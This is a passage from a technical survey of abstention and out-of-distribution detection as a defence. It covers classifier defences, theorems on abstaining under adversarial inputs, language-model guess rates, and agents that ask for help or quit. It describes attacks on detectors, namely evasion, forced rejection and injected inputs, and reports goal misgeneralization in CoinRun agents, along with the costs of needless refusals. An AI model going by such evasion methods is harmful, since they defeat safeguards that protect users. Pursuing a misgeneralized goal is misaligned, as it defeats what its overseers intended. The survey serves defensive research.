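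### Choosing between the defences

HALO, ROSS and ProoD have all been tested on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 classifier, which allows a rough comparison. The results under attack for HALO and ROSS are averages over the same six datasets, while ProoD's result is for images of house numbers.

| | HALO | ROSS with fDBD | ProoD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC on house numbers, no attack | 94.6% | 83.9% | 98.3% |
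| Largest change to a pixel value | 8/255 | 8/255 | about 2.5/255 |
| AUROC under forced rejection | 77.8% | 59.1% | not covered |
| AUROC under evasion | 79.6% | 58.8% | at least 53.3% |
| Classifier accuracy | 84% | unchanged | 95% |
| Outliers needed for training | yes | no | yes |
| Main cost | adversarial training | 25 runs per input | a second, small network |

HALO has the best measured resistance to attack, but its classifier makes about three times as many mistakes on ordinary images as ProoD's. Training HALO took an hour and a quarter on one high-end processor, and attacking every training batch takes much more computation with larger images. Meinke and colleagues considered ACET and ATOM infeasible to train at ImageNet's resolution.

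ROSS is the easiest to add to an existing system. It can do its 25 runs in parallel, and Stoica and colleagues measured an increase in processing time from 9.6 to 11.4 milliseconds per image. It suits a developer who cannot retrain the classifier and can tolerate more needless refusals.

ProoD is the better choice for a developer who mainly fears evasion and cannot give up accuracy, though its proof covers only small changes. Meinke and colleagues also attached their discriminator to an adversarially trained classifier, which improved detection both with and without an attack. That combination also offers some resistance to forced rejection, but it lowers accuracy, as adversarial training usually does, and the proof still covers only evasion.

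## What can be proved about abstention as a defence

ProoD's certificate covers small changes to pixel values. Other theorems apply to any input the attacker submits, or establish limits that no detector can beat. Each result depends on what the attacker may do and what the system knows beforehand. For instance, the Chernoff–Stein lemma describes how fast a batch test's miss rate falls as the batch grows, but it assumes that the hostile inputs come from one fixed distribution, and attackers can break that assumption by changing tactics.

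### Abstaining where equally good classifiers disagree

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proves that a system can limit both its errors and its needless refusals even when an attacker chooses the test inputs freely. To do this, the system must see the whole batch of unlabelled test inputs before deciding which to refuse.

The theorem covers tasks with two labels, such as deciding whether an image is explicit. It assumes that a fixed rule gives the correct label for every input, and that the developer knows a family of classifiers that includes this rule. The attacker knows the rule, the training data, the classifier and the abstention method, has unlimited computing power, and can replace any number of test inputs with anything. But the attacker can't change the rule or corrupt the training examples.

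Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier h that fits all the training examples.
2. Among the other classifiers in the family that fit them all, find the one that disagrees with h on the most test inputs not yet refused.
3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the batch, refuse every input on which they disagree and return to step 2. Otherwise stop, and use h to answer the rest.

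Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label is "yes" at or above some unknown threshold. The highest training example labelled "no" is at 0.48 and the lowest labelled "yes" is at 0.53, so any threshold between them fits. The classifier uses 0.50, but the true threshold is 0.52. An attacker who knows this submits 0.51 thirty times in a batch of 100, and the classifier gets all thirty wrong. Rejectron finds that a threshold of 0.52 fits the training data equally well and disagrees with the classifier on those thirty inputs. With ε at 5%, Rejectron refuses everything from 0.50 up to 0.52. If ordinary inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it refuses only 2% of them.

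In this example, the system could have refused every input between 0.48 and 0.53 without looking at the test batch. That doesn't work for more flexible families of classifiers. Suppose the correct label is "yes" inside some unknown interval and "no" elsewhere, and every training example is a "no". A short interval could fit between any two neighbouring training examples, so the classifiers that fit the data disagree about every new input, and a system that refused whenever they disagreed would refuse everything.

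However, one interval can fit into only one gap. Suppose h labels every input "no", 70 of the 100 test inputs each fall into a gap of their own, and the other 30 share one gap. Rejectron abstains on the 30 and labels the other 70 "no", with at most one mistake.

The limit on errors follows from the stopping condition. The true rule fits the training data, so it is one of the classifiers Rejectron compares with h. When Rejectron stops, none of these classifiers disagrees with h on more than a fraction ε of the batch, so h gives wrong answers on at most that fraction.

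The limit on needless refusals holds because the refused region has a fairly simple shape and contains no training examples. The shape is fairly simple because each round adds more than a share ε of the batch to the region, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. If a simple region contains none of a large number of ordinary inputs, it is unlikely to contain a large share of future ones.

With n training examples and n test inputs, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that both rates are at most

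√((2d/n) · log₂ 2n) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ)

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here d is the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension, the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. For thresholds d is 1, because no threshold can label the lower of two numbers "yes" and the higher one "no". With n = 10,000 and δ = 1%, the limit is 5.4%. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on √(d/n) for every family by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

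The formula gives no useful guarantee for neural networks. A network's VC dimension, d, is typically at least as large as its number of weights, and when d is one million, a limit of 5% would require nearly 30 billion labelled examples. If the labels are imperfect, so that even the best classifier in the family is wrong on 2% of inputs, no method can guarantee to keep both rates below 5%.

The theorem also assumes that every input has a correct label. This makes sense for detecting explicit images, since any image either is explicit or isn't. It doesn't fit a classifier of cats, dogs and horses that is shown a teapot, because none of those labels is correct.

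Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified version that trains one model to tell training inputs from test inputs and abstains on those that clearly belong to the test set. The classifier had learned eight lowercase letters. Half of the inputs in one test were capitals, and half in another were almost identical copies of a few letters that the classifier got wrong. The simplified version had low rates of errors and needless refusals in both tests. SelectiveNet, a network that learns to abstain without seeing the test batch, had an error rate of 0.8% in the test with capitals and 77% in the test with repeated mistakes.

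### A fixed cost for each refusal

*Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) gets a stronger result by giving each refusal a fixed penalty c, as in Chow's rule. The attacker has the same powers as before, and the system again needs correctly labelled training data, a known family of classifiers and the whole test batch.

Their method chooses which inputs to refuse so that the largest possible loss is as small as it can be, given that any classifier in the family that fits the training data could be the true rule. In the interval example with c = 0.1, answering everything risks 30 mistakes, an average loss of 0.30 per input. Refusing everything gives an average loss of 0.10. Refusing only the 30 inputs that share a gap gives a loss of 3 from the refusals and at most 1 from a mistake, an average of at most 0.04.

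With probability at least 1 − δ, the average loss is at most

c · (share of test inputs altered) + (2d · log₂ 2n + log₂(1/δ))/n.

The first term is the loss the system would incur if it abstained on exactly the inputs the attacker had altered. The second is the usual allowance for learning from n examples, and it shrinks like 1/n rather than 1/√n. With 20% of the inputs altered, c = 0.1, d = 1, n = 10,000 and δ = 1%, the limit is 2% + 0.35%.

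This is consistent with the √(d/n) limit on Rejectron. Rejectron must also keep refusals low on ordinary inputs, even if the test batch contains no ordinary inputs. Kalai and Kanade penalise only refusals in the test batch.

When the test inputs are drawn from a distribution Q rather than chosen by an attacker, the first term becomes c times the total variation distance between Q and the training distribution P. That distance is the sum of Q(x) − P(x) over all inputs x that are more probable under Q. It can't exceed √(D(Q‖P)/2), so a small KL divergence guarantees a small extra loss. But this divergence is between the distributions of the full inputs, and a batch test on predicted labels can only underestimate it.

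Total variation can also make the problem look worse than it is. If training inputs fall evenly between 0 and 1 and test inputs fall evenly between 0 and 0.5, the distance is 0.5, although the training data cover every test input. Kalai and Kanade therefore prove a tighter bound. For any k of at least 1, the expected loss is at most

c · Σ max(Q(x) − k·P(x), 0) + k · (2d · log₂ 3n)/n.

With k = 2 the sum in this example is zero, and the only penalty for the shift is that the learning term doubles.

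### Conservative classifiers

Jessica Taylor reached a bound of the same form earlier, in a post called *conservative classifiers*. Taylor's argument makes no assumption about the family of classifiers, but it requires a known training distribution P and a system that can predict the test distribution Q. The only assumption about the classifier is that its average loss on training inputs is at most e. An imagined adversary decides which inputs that loss falls on.

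Let π(x) be the probability that the system answers input x, and let c again be the cost of a refusal. (The post sets e to 1, which only changes the units.) The adversary does the most damage by putting all the loss on a single input. An average of e then allows a loss of e/P(x) at that input, so the expected loss from answering is e·Q(x)·π(x)/P(x). To keep this below k·e whichever input the adversary picks, the system needs

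π(x) ≤ k · P(x)/Q(x) for every x.

Refusals cost money, so the system should answer as often as the constraint allows, which gives π(x) = min(1, k·P(x)/Q(x)). The worst-case expected cost is then

c · Σ max(Q(x) − k·P(x), 0) + k·e,

and the system picks the k that makes this smallest. The formula matches the tighter bound above, with the known training loss e in place of the learning term.

For example, suppose a classifier has an error rate of 1% in training, and 1% of its training images show rare animals. It might be wrong about every rare animal and right about everything else. If rare animals make up half of the test images, classifying every image could give an error rate of 50%. With c = 0.1, the best k is about 0.5. The system then classifies all the common animals and only about 1% of the rare ones, and its worst-case loss is 0.055 per image. Abstaining on every image would give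 a loss of 0.10.

The rule depends on Q(x)/P(x), whose logarithm is also the score in the dual KL estimate of Garg and colleagues. The post acknowledges that the method needs accurate predictions of the test distribution. Kalai and Kanade don't need to know either distribution, but they need a test batch and must assume that some classifier in the family is always right.

The post lists other weaknesses. If inputs carry timestamps, every new input is later than all the training data, so the system refuses almost everything. The argument also fails when the system's answers influence later inputs. Taylor also worries that the rule occasionally answers even very strange inputs. In the animal example, a cautious developer could instead refuse every rare animal, which would raise the worst-case loss by only about 1%.

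### Detecting altered images is nearly as hard as classifying them

The guarantees so far don't help a system classify slightly altered images correctly. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that anyone with a detector that withstands changes of size ε could build a classifier that withstands changes of size ε/2. Researchers have often assumed that detecting slightly altered images is easier than classifying them correctly.

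Say that a detector is robust on an image x if it labels x correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the correct label or refuses. The attacker knows everything about the system and may make any alteration within the limit. The new classifier uses only the detector and needs no further training data:

1. Run the detector on the image received, x̂. If it accepts x̂, return its label.
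2. If it refuses, search all the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and return that image's label. If there is none, guess.

Suppose the detector is robust on x, and the attacker changes x by at most ε/2 to produce x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, its label is correct, because x̂ is within ε of x. If the detector refuses x̂, the search will find an accepted image within ε/2 of x̂, because x is one. The search may return a different image, x′, but x′ is within ε/2 of x̂ and x̂ is within ε/2 of x, so x′ is within ε of x. Since the detector accepts x′, its label is correct too.

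Error-correcting codes work the same way. If a sender transmits every bit three times, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but correct only one.

The reverse construction also works for the usual pixel distances. Given a classifier that withstands changes of ε/2, a detector can refuse any image within ε/2 of one that the classifier labels differently. This detector withstands changes of ε, but it also refuses ordinary images on which the classifier isn't robust.

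Tramèr used the result to check the published claims of 14 detectors. The claims for twelve of them implied a classifier far more robust than the best one known at the time. The table shows four detectors whose methods appeared earlier. The third column gives the share of images on which each detector was robust, according to its published results.

| Detector | Data and limit on changes | Claimed by the detector | Best known classifier at half the limit |
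|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST, 0.5 per pixel value | at least 98% | 94% |
| Lee and colleagues (Mahalanobis) | CIFAR-10, 20/255 per pixel value | at least 81% | 59% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2 size of 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet, 10/255 per pixel value | at least 76% | 30% |

None of the papers announced a breakthrough in classification. A likelier explanation for their results is that most of them tested only fixed attacks. Carlini and Wagner, among others, later broke many of these detectors. Another paper claimed that its detector resisted changes to MNIST digits with an L2 size of 8.9. That is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could replace a digit with one from another class.

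The new classifier is too slow to use because step 2 requires searching a vast number of images for one that a neural network accepts. This weakens the conclusion, since a robust but impractically slow classifier might exist without a breakthrough, and the detector might still be easy to build. Tramèr replies that nobody knows how to turn extra computation into robustness. The main obstacle seems to be a shortage of data, since adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images but not on new ones, and the construction needs no more data than the detector. This is a reason to distrust a surprising claim about a detector, but it doesn't prove the claim false.

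Results for certified defences closely match the predicted factor of two. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier that Tramèr cites provably classified 39% of images correctly under changes of up to 4/255. A certified detector reached 37% at 8/255.

The theorem applies only to altered images that have a correct label. It places no limit on detecting altered OOD images, such as teapots, so it neither supports nor undermines the results for ProoD and HALO on those images.

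### When OOD detection cannot be learned

Most detectors are trained only on ID data. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, ask when such training can be enough. They assume the developer knows a set of possible pairs of ID and OOD distributions, and an adversary may pick any pair from it. Detection is learnable if some algorithm, given enough ID examples and no OOD ones, gets as close as desired to the best detector in its family for every pair.

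When the ID and OOD distributions overlap, detection is generally not learnable. Suppose the same blurry shape is equally common in both distributions. The system should answer on that shape if 1% of all inputs are OOD and refuse if 99% are. The training data are the same in both cases, so no algorithm can be right in both.

Fang and colleagues prove that detection remains unlearnable over all non-overlapping pairs of in-distribution and OOD distributions if the family of detectors has a finite VC dimension, can flag any given input as OOD, and includes detectors that accept infinitely many different inputs. Neural networks of a fixed size generally have a finite VC dimension. For fully connected networks, detection is learnable over all these pairs only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but the number of possible CIFAR-10 images has about 7,400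 digits, and the network would have to be flexible enough to separate them in almost any way.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that the problem remains even when any detector is allowed. Suppose ordinary inputs are equally likely to be any of a million separate points, the developer has 1,000 examples, and all the OOD inputs are at one other point. A system that accepts points it has never seen misses every OOD input, while one that refuses them refuses 99.9% of the ordinary inputs. Collecting more examples doesn't solve this in general, because the number of ordinary points not yet seen remains unknown. If 20% of inputs are OOD, no algorithm can guarantee an expected error rate below 16%, while accepting everything gives 20%.

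Detection becomes learnable if a known gap separates ID inputs from OOD inputs. If every OOD input is more than a distance τ from every possible ID input, the system can accept any input within τ of a training example. It never accepts an OOD input, and it refuses fewer ID inputs as the training set grows. If the developer also knows how widely the ID inputs can spread, they can calculate in advance how many training examples are enough.

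That number can be enormous. A line of length 1 divides into ten cells of length 0.1, but a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 divides into ten billion cells of that width. The training set needs an example in or near almost every cell that ordinary inputs occupy.

The gap is a plausible assumption for far-OOD images in a well-chosen feature space, and it helps explain why distance scores often work. It is much less plausible under attack, because an attacker evades a distance score by moving an OOD input close to the training features. Garov and Chaudhuri also prove that detection is learnable without a gap if the two distributions don't overlap and at least one has a smooth probability density with a known limit on how fast it changes. An attacker who submits thousands of copies of one image violates that limit for the OOD distribution, so the result would then hold only if the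 ID distribution satisfied it.

These negative results are compatible with the guarantee for Rejectron because the two theories define errors differently. Fang and colleagues count every accepted OOD input as an error. Under Rejectron's guarantee, an accepted OOD input is an error only if it is labelled incorrectly. Rejectron also receives the test batch before choosing which inputs to reject.

### Inputs that arrive one at a time

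Many systems have to respond to each input before they see the next. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, February 2026) and *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, February 2026) study this case. Out of T inputs, some come from a fixed distribution, and an attacker injects any number of others. The system answers or abstains on each input without being told which kind it is, and then learns the correct label. As with Rejectron, a fixed rule from a known family determines all the labels.

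Every wrong answer counts as an error, as does every refusal of an ordinary input, but refusing an injected input does not. In earlier work, Surbhi Goel and colleagues showed that a system that knows the distribution of ordinary inputs can keep its expected total of errors over T inputs to about d² · log T, where log T is about 14 for a million inputs.

Edelman and Goel prove that without this knowledge the total can be at least on the order of √T, even when the VC dimension is 1. For a million inputs, √T is 1,000, and their proof uses a tree with 1,000 levels and 1,000 branches at every node. The correct label is "yes" for the nodes on one secret path from the root and "no" for all others. The inputs arrive in 1,000 periods of 1,000. Each period's inputs are drawn at random from the nodes directly below one node on the path, and the next period moves one node down the path.

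The inputs are ordinary in one period, chosen at random, and the attacker injects them in all the others. The system can't tell which period is which, so each refusal has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being needless. Until the right branch appears, answering "no" has a similar chance of being wrong, and answering "yes" is nearly always wrong. Whatever the system does, it risks about one error per thousand inputs, or on the order of 1,000 errors in a million. A system that knew the distribution would recognise the ordinary period and could abstain in all the others without error.

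Yu and Blanchard prove a tradeoff between wrong answers and needless refusals. For any α between 0 and 1, some attacker can force every algorithm to make, on average, at least T^α/32 wrong answers or at least T^(1−α)/2 needless refusals. Their algorithm, AbstainBoost, guarantees at most about T^(3α) wrong answers and d² · T^(1−α) needless refusals for any α up to 1/3. The table applies these rates to a million inputs, leaving out d, constant factors and logarithms.

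| Wrong answers allowed | Needless refusals that an attacker can force | Needless refusals that AbstainBoost guarantees not to exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 32 (T^1/4) | 31,600 (T^3/4) | 316,000 (T^11/12) |
| 1,000 (T^1/2) | 1,000 (T^1/2) | 100,000 (T^5/6) |
| 31,600 (T^3/4) | 32 (T^1/4) | 31,600 (T^3/4) |

All the exponents of T in the table are below 1, so errors become a smaller share of the inputs as T grows. A total of T^(3/4) errors is 3.2% of a million inputs and 1% of a hundred million. The gap between the last two columns is still open in general. For families with a VC dimension of 1, earlier algorithms match the lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

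The omitted factors matter in practice. AbstainBoost's bound on refusals includes a factor of (log T)^(5/3), where T is the number of inputs, and this is about 80 for a million inputs. With d = 1 and α = 1/4, the bound is larger than the number of inputs until T reaches about half a billion. So the theorem shows that learning is possible in principle, but it doesn't give a developer a usable error rate.

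AbstainBoost's guarantee covers all families with a finite VC dimension, but only against attackers who fix their injected inputs in advance. Against attackers who react to the system's answers, Yu and Blanchard prove similar rates for some families, including linear classifiers, and leave the general case open. For linear classifiers with two features, Edelman and Goel prove a better combined rate of T^(2/3), or 10,000 errors in a million inputs, ignoring logarithmic factors.

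Both papers mainly assume that the system learns the correct label after every input. Yu and Blanchard also cover a version in which it learns the label only when it has answered. Neither version covers a system with human review, where the labels come mostly from the inputs the system refused.

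## Abstention by language models and agents

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, a softmax gives a probability to every token in a vocabulary of many thousands, and the system picks one. Each step is therefore a classification, but much of the defence described so far needs things a language model doesn't have.

One requirement of the Kullback–Leibler divergence test is a known training distribution. Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a research agenda from Berkeley, points out that companies do not release most language models' training data, so outsiders have nothing to compare a prompt with. Developers who have the data face another difficulty, because training happens in stages. A prompt can be unlike anything in the later stage, which teaches the model to hold a conversation, and still resemble many pages in the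 huge collection of text used in the earlier stage.

Language models have no fixed list of classes, so there are no class means for a Mahalanobis distance and no class templates for KL matching. The uniform distribution is also a poor reference, because a spread-out softmax output is normal when many continuations are reasonable, as dozens are after "My favourite city is". Training on outliers with a uniform target would only teach the model to write gibberish. Developers want the model to write a sentence such as "I don't know", which makes refusal one more output that training can encourage or discourage.

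Not knowing a fact is also different from receiving an OOD input. Asking who was runner-up in a village chess tournament in 1937 is a familiar kind of question, but the model may never have seen the answer. A sum in an invented notation may be unlike anything in the training data and still be easy. Plaut treats uncertainty as a useful proxy for distribution shift where nobody can measure the shift directly, but the proxy would be wrong in both of these examples.

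### Scores that carry over

The maximum softmax probability still works when the answer is a single token. Plaut and two colleagues tested 15 language models on five sets of multiple-choice questions, using the probability of the chosen letter as the model's confidence. Models without further training for conversation were well calibrated, meaning that they were right about 80% of the time when the top probability was 80%. Chat models, which have had this training, were badly calibrated, and the more capable ones were no better calibrated.

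In both groups, however, answers with a higher probability were more likely to be right, and this link was stronger in more capable models. Plaut gives the example of a model whose top probability is always 0.9 when it is right and 0.8 when it is wrong. These values don't match the model's actual chance of being right, but abstaining below 0.85 would catch every mistake. A developer therefore has to set the threshold from labelled examples rather than take it from Chow's rule.

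Longer answers are harder to score, because the probability of a sentence is the product of its token probabilities. A sentence of twenty tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of only 0.12, even if the only doubt is about the wording. One workaround is to sample ten answers to the question and group them by meaning. If eight answers share one meaning and two share another, the entropy over the groups is 0.50 nats, compared with 2.30 nats if all ten differ in meaning.

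The KL divergence can similarly compare a model's answers to two phrasings of a question. Suppose the model answers "1912" nine times in ten to one phrasing and twice in ten to the other, and otherwise answers "1921". The divergence between the two sets of frequencies is 1.15 nats, a strong sign that the model does not answer the question consistently. This test works on the same idea as comparing a photograph with its mirror image and has the same weakness, since a model that gives one wrong answer every time looks perfectly reliable. It also multiplies the computation needed.

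### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, launched the AA-Omniscience benchmark in November 2025. It argued that most tests encourage guessing because they reward right answers and do not penalise wrong ones. AA-Omniscience penalises wrong answers but not refusals, and Artificial Analysis describes a score of zero as equal numbers of right and wrong answers. If a wrong answer lowers the score as much as a right one raises it, guessing raises the expected score only when the guess is more likely right than wrong, whereas without the penalty any guess that might be right raises the expected score.

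The current version has 3,000 open-ended questions. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. In November 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), this rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum reasoning effort. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from late October, gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

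We can also use the October figures to estimate how each model handled a hundred questions. The accuracy of the two Gemini models is published, and we can calculate Opus 5.5's from its overall score of 48 and its guess rate.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Refused | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |

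This is a trade-off between errors and coverage, and the best model depends on how much harm a wrong answer does relative to the benefit of a right one. Argon is better than Carbon if the harm is more than about four times the benefit. Opus 5.5 is better than Carbon only if the harm is less than about 0.6 times the benefit.

A model that knows more facts does not necessarily guess less. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model, 57%, but a guess rate of 86%. GPT-6 Astra's guess rate in September was 51%, against 92% for its predecessor, and Artificial Analysis (2026) reports no loss of accuracy. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed some questions, added others and corrected ambiguous ones, so rates from before and after the change should be compared with care. On the new version, GPT-6.2 Astra's guess rate was 59%, which is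 worse than GPT-6 Astra's 50%.

The guess rate leaves out every question the model got right, so GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of its answers are wrong. A model with 90% accuracy and a guess rate of 60% would give six wrong answers per hundred questions. Companies also use the term "hallucination rate" for other measures. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra gave a rate of 4.2%, later changed to 2%. Both figures are so far below 51% that they can hardly measure the same thing as the guess rate.

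AA-Omniscience tests how models handle missing knowledge, so a low guess rate on it is not evidence that a model will recognise an OOD input or notice that a request leaves out something essential.

### Abandoning a line of reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the probability that the final answer will be right can change as they write. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) propose estimating that probability at every token. A right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and stopping early earns r, the value of the fallback. The system stops as soon as the estimate drops below r. This is Chow's rule applied at every token, with r in place of 1 − c.

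To estimate the probability, they have the model solve many problems, and they mark each solution right or wrong. They then train a small network to predict the finished solution's mark from the model's internal features at each token. Every token in a solution that ends in a wrong answer is therefore labelled wrong, even if the solution started well.

They prove that, with exact probabilities, stopping this way earns at least as much on average as either always finishing or deciding from the question alone. The rule can still stop too soon. Suppose r is 0.3 and the next line of a calculation will show for certain whether the answer will be right, with a 25% chance that it will be. The rule stops now and earns 0.3. Waiting one line and then stopping only if the answer will be wrong earns 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.3 ≈ 0.48 on average.

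Davidov and colleagues acknowledge this value of waiting. They also prove that their rule is the best possible for a model that already earns the highest possible reward without abstaining. But such a model would always give the correct answer when one exists, so the theorem has little relevance to models that make mistakes.

In their theory, Davidov and colleagues use the KL divergence as a training penalty. Developers who train a language model with rewards often subtract from the reward an amount proportional to the model's divergence from an earlier version, to stop it from drifting too far. The earlier version never produces the stop signal, so using the signal at all would make the divergence infinite. Davidov and colleagues therefore apply the penalty only to ordinary tokens.

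They tested the rule on two small models. The table gives accuracy on competition mathematics problems from OlympiadBench, among the problems each system answered.

| Model | Answers everything | Best rival method, 90% refused | Stopping midway, 90% refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 16% | 34% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43% | 75% | 91% |

The competing methods determined whether to abstain either from the question alone or after a fixed number of tokens. One method was to ask the model whether it could answer the question correctly, which on mathematics was often no better than never abstaining.

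Refusing 90% of problems loses many correct answers, though. Out of 100 problems, Qwen went from 43 right and 57 wrong answers to about 9 right and 1 wrong. That trade-off is worthwhile only if a refusal is worth at least 0.38 of a right answer. On easier school problems, both models' accuracy rose from just under 90% to 92% when they refused one problem in ten.

A network trained on the school problems worked almost as well on OlympiadBench as one trained on OlympiadBench itself. This is encouraging, but both sets are mathematics, and neither model is close to the current frontier. The method also needs the model's internal features, so customers who can only send prompts and read replies cannot use it.

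### Plaut's argument for caution

A system that acts needs more than a good score, because it can do damage by deleting a file or making a wrong payment before anyone reviews the action. Plaut argues that many safety failures happen because an AI system meets a situation that differs from its training, and that developers can't prevent this because the world changes and no training set covers every case. Better learning can't always supply the right answer either. In Plaut's example, a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered surface finds a vase in the way. Its training data are equally consistent with breaking the vase being good, bad or unimportant.

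Somebody therefore has to tell the robot, but a person can't watch every robot all the time. Plaut concludes that the agent itself should recognise the unfamiliar situation, ask for help, and do nothing risky until help arrives.

Plaut accepts the objection that an agent with bad aims would hide its uncertainty, and presents the approach as part of training an agent to be safe, not as a way to detect an unsafe one. The argument also does not cover failures that were already present in training, or harm that arises when several agents interact, even if each is safe alone.

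Some theory supports the argument. Trial and error is useless to an agent whose first action leads to a reward of either 1 for ever or 0 for ever, because the first mistake is permanent. Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent with a mentor can do nearly as well as the mentor while asking for help less and less often, even when mistakes are irreversible. The proof assumes that lessons from one situation carry over to similar ones, and that the agent can measure similarity perfectly, which no existing OOD detector does.

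Liaw and Plaut later replace the mentor with a safe fallback that earns nothing. The agent never acts in situations too far from familiar ones. In closer situations, it acts until it has enough evidence that acting in that kind of situation does worse than the fallback. This provably works in the long run if rewards change gradually as situations become less familiar and each situation arises independently of the others.

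### Asking for help in CoinRun

CoinRun, a simple video game, can test whether an agent recognises an out-of-distribution situation. The agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin, which in training is always at the right-hand end. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) showed that when the coin is somewhere else, the agent tends to run past it to the end of the level. It had learned to go right, which in training always led to the coin. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization.

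Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let the agent ask for help from a mentor, a second agent that had trained with the coin in random places. The first agent's softmax gives each possible action a probability, so the usual scores apply. Trinh and colleagues tried five of them, including the maximum probability and the entropy. All five beat never asking, but asking at random moments did significantly better. The agent rarely asked when it passed the coin and mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had made the mistake.

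Czempin and colleagues (2026), whose results Plaut reports, changed the rules so that the mentor plays the rest of the level once the agent has asked for help. They compared each method with a baseline in which a coin toss at the start of a level determines whether the agent asks. The two best methods were to ask when the maximum action probability falls below a threshold and to ask with a small fixed probability at every step. An ensemble of networks did no better than the baseline, and neither did Deep SVDD, a standard detector that measures how far an observation lies from the centre of the training observations.

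The two studies agree more than they seem to, because Trinh and colleagues' random baseline also asked with a fixed probability at every step, and that method was at or near the top in both. It works because an agent that has missed the coin keeps playing and so has more chances to ask. With a probability of 0.1% per step, an agent that finishes in 100 steps asks about 10% of the time, and one that wanders for 1,000 steps asks 63% of the time. The maximum-probability threshold was therefore only a modest success, since a rule that doesn't use the screen did about as well.

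Plaut and colleagues suggest that the detectors failed because a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than those in most OOD research. Trinh and colleagues suggest more specifically that the agent's internal features do not represent the coin at all. They trained a helper on the test levels to decide when to request help. Given the screen, it requested help on 11.4% of steps with the coin in view and never otherwise. Given only the agent's features, it requested help less often with the coin in view (6.1%) than without it (13.4%), and seemed to respond to ledges instead. This result is suggestive but not conclusive, because ledges may have been an easier cue than a faint trace of the coin. The explanation would also not account for the failure of a detector that works from the raw screen.

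The test has other limits. Going to the wall does no harm in CoinRun, so an agent can ask late without penalty. Plaut proposes a version in which reaching the wrong goal kills the agent, which would remove the advantage of asking late. The returns in Czempin and colleagues' published plot range only from about 8.2 to 9.6, where a coin is worth 10, so the differences between methods are small.

More varied training can solve this particular problem without a detector. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. But the developer has to know in advance that the coin's position will change.

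### Changes that detectors do catch

Detectors for agents work better when the change affects how the environment responds to the agent. *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found that ensembles reliably recognised modified environments, and were more accurate when the modification was stronger. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) describes a detector that predicts the next state from the current state and action, and flags abnormal transitions. It outperformed earlier detectors in four simulated control tasks when the researchers disturbed the agent's actions or changed the physics. It would probably miss a moved coin, which does neither.

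Setting a threshold is harder for an agent than for a classifier, because each action affects what the agent sees next. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that detector scores drift upwards during an episode even when nothing is wrong, so a fixed threshold will produce more false alarms the longer the agent runs. Comparing each score with the usual score at the same point in other normal episodes removes the shared drift.

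### Letting a language model agent quit

Language model agents use tools such as web browsers and code, and they don't choose from a short list of actions whose probabilities a developer could threshold. In work that Plaut describes, Bonagiri and colleagues (2025) told agents in the prompt that they could quit. The researchers ran 12 models on 144 simulated tasks, and another language model graded each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

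| Instruction | Change in safety | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent may quit at any time | +0.17 | −0.01 |
| The agent must quit in listed situations | +0.40 | −0.03 |

The listed situations included being unable to rule out bad consequences and needing more information to act safely. Safety improved more for the commercial models, by 0.64 on average, although some also lost more helpfulness.

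The experiment did not test a prompt that asks the model to be careful without mentioning quitting, so part of the gain may come from the reminder about safety. Quitting also depends on the model detecting the danger. An agent that has learned the wrong goal, like the one that runs past the coin, may detect no reason to quit.
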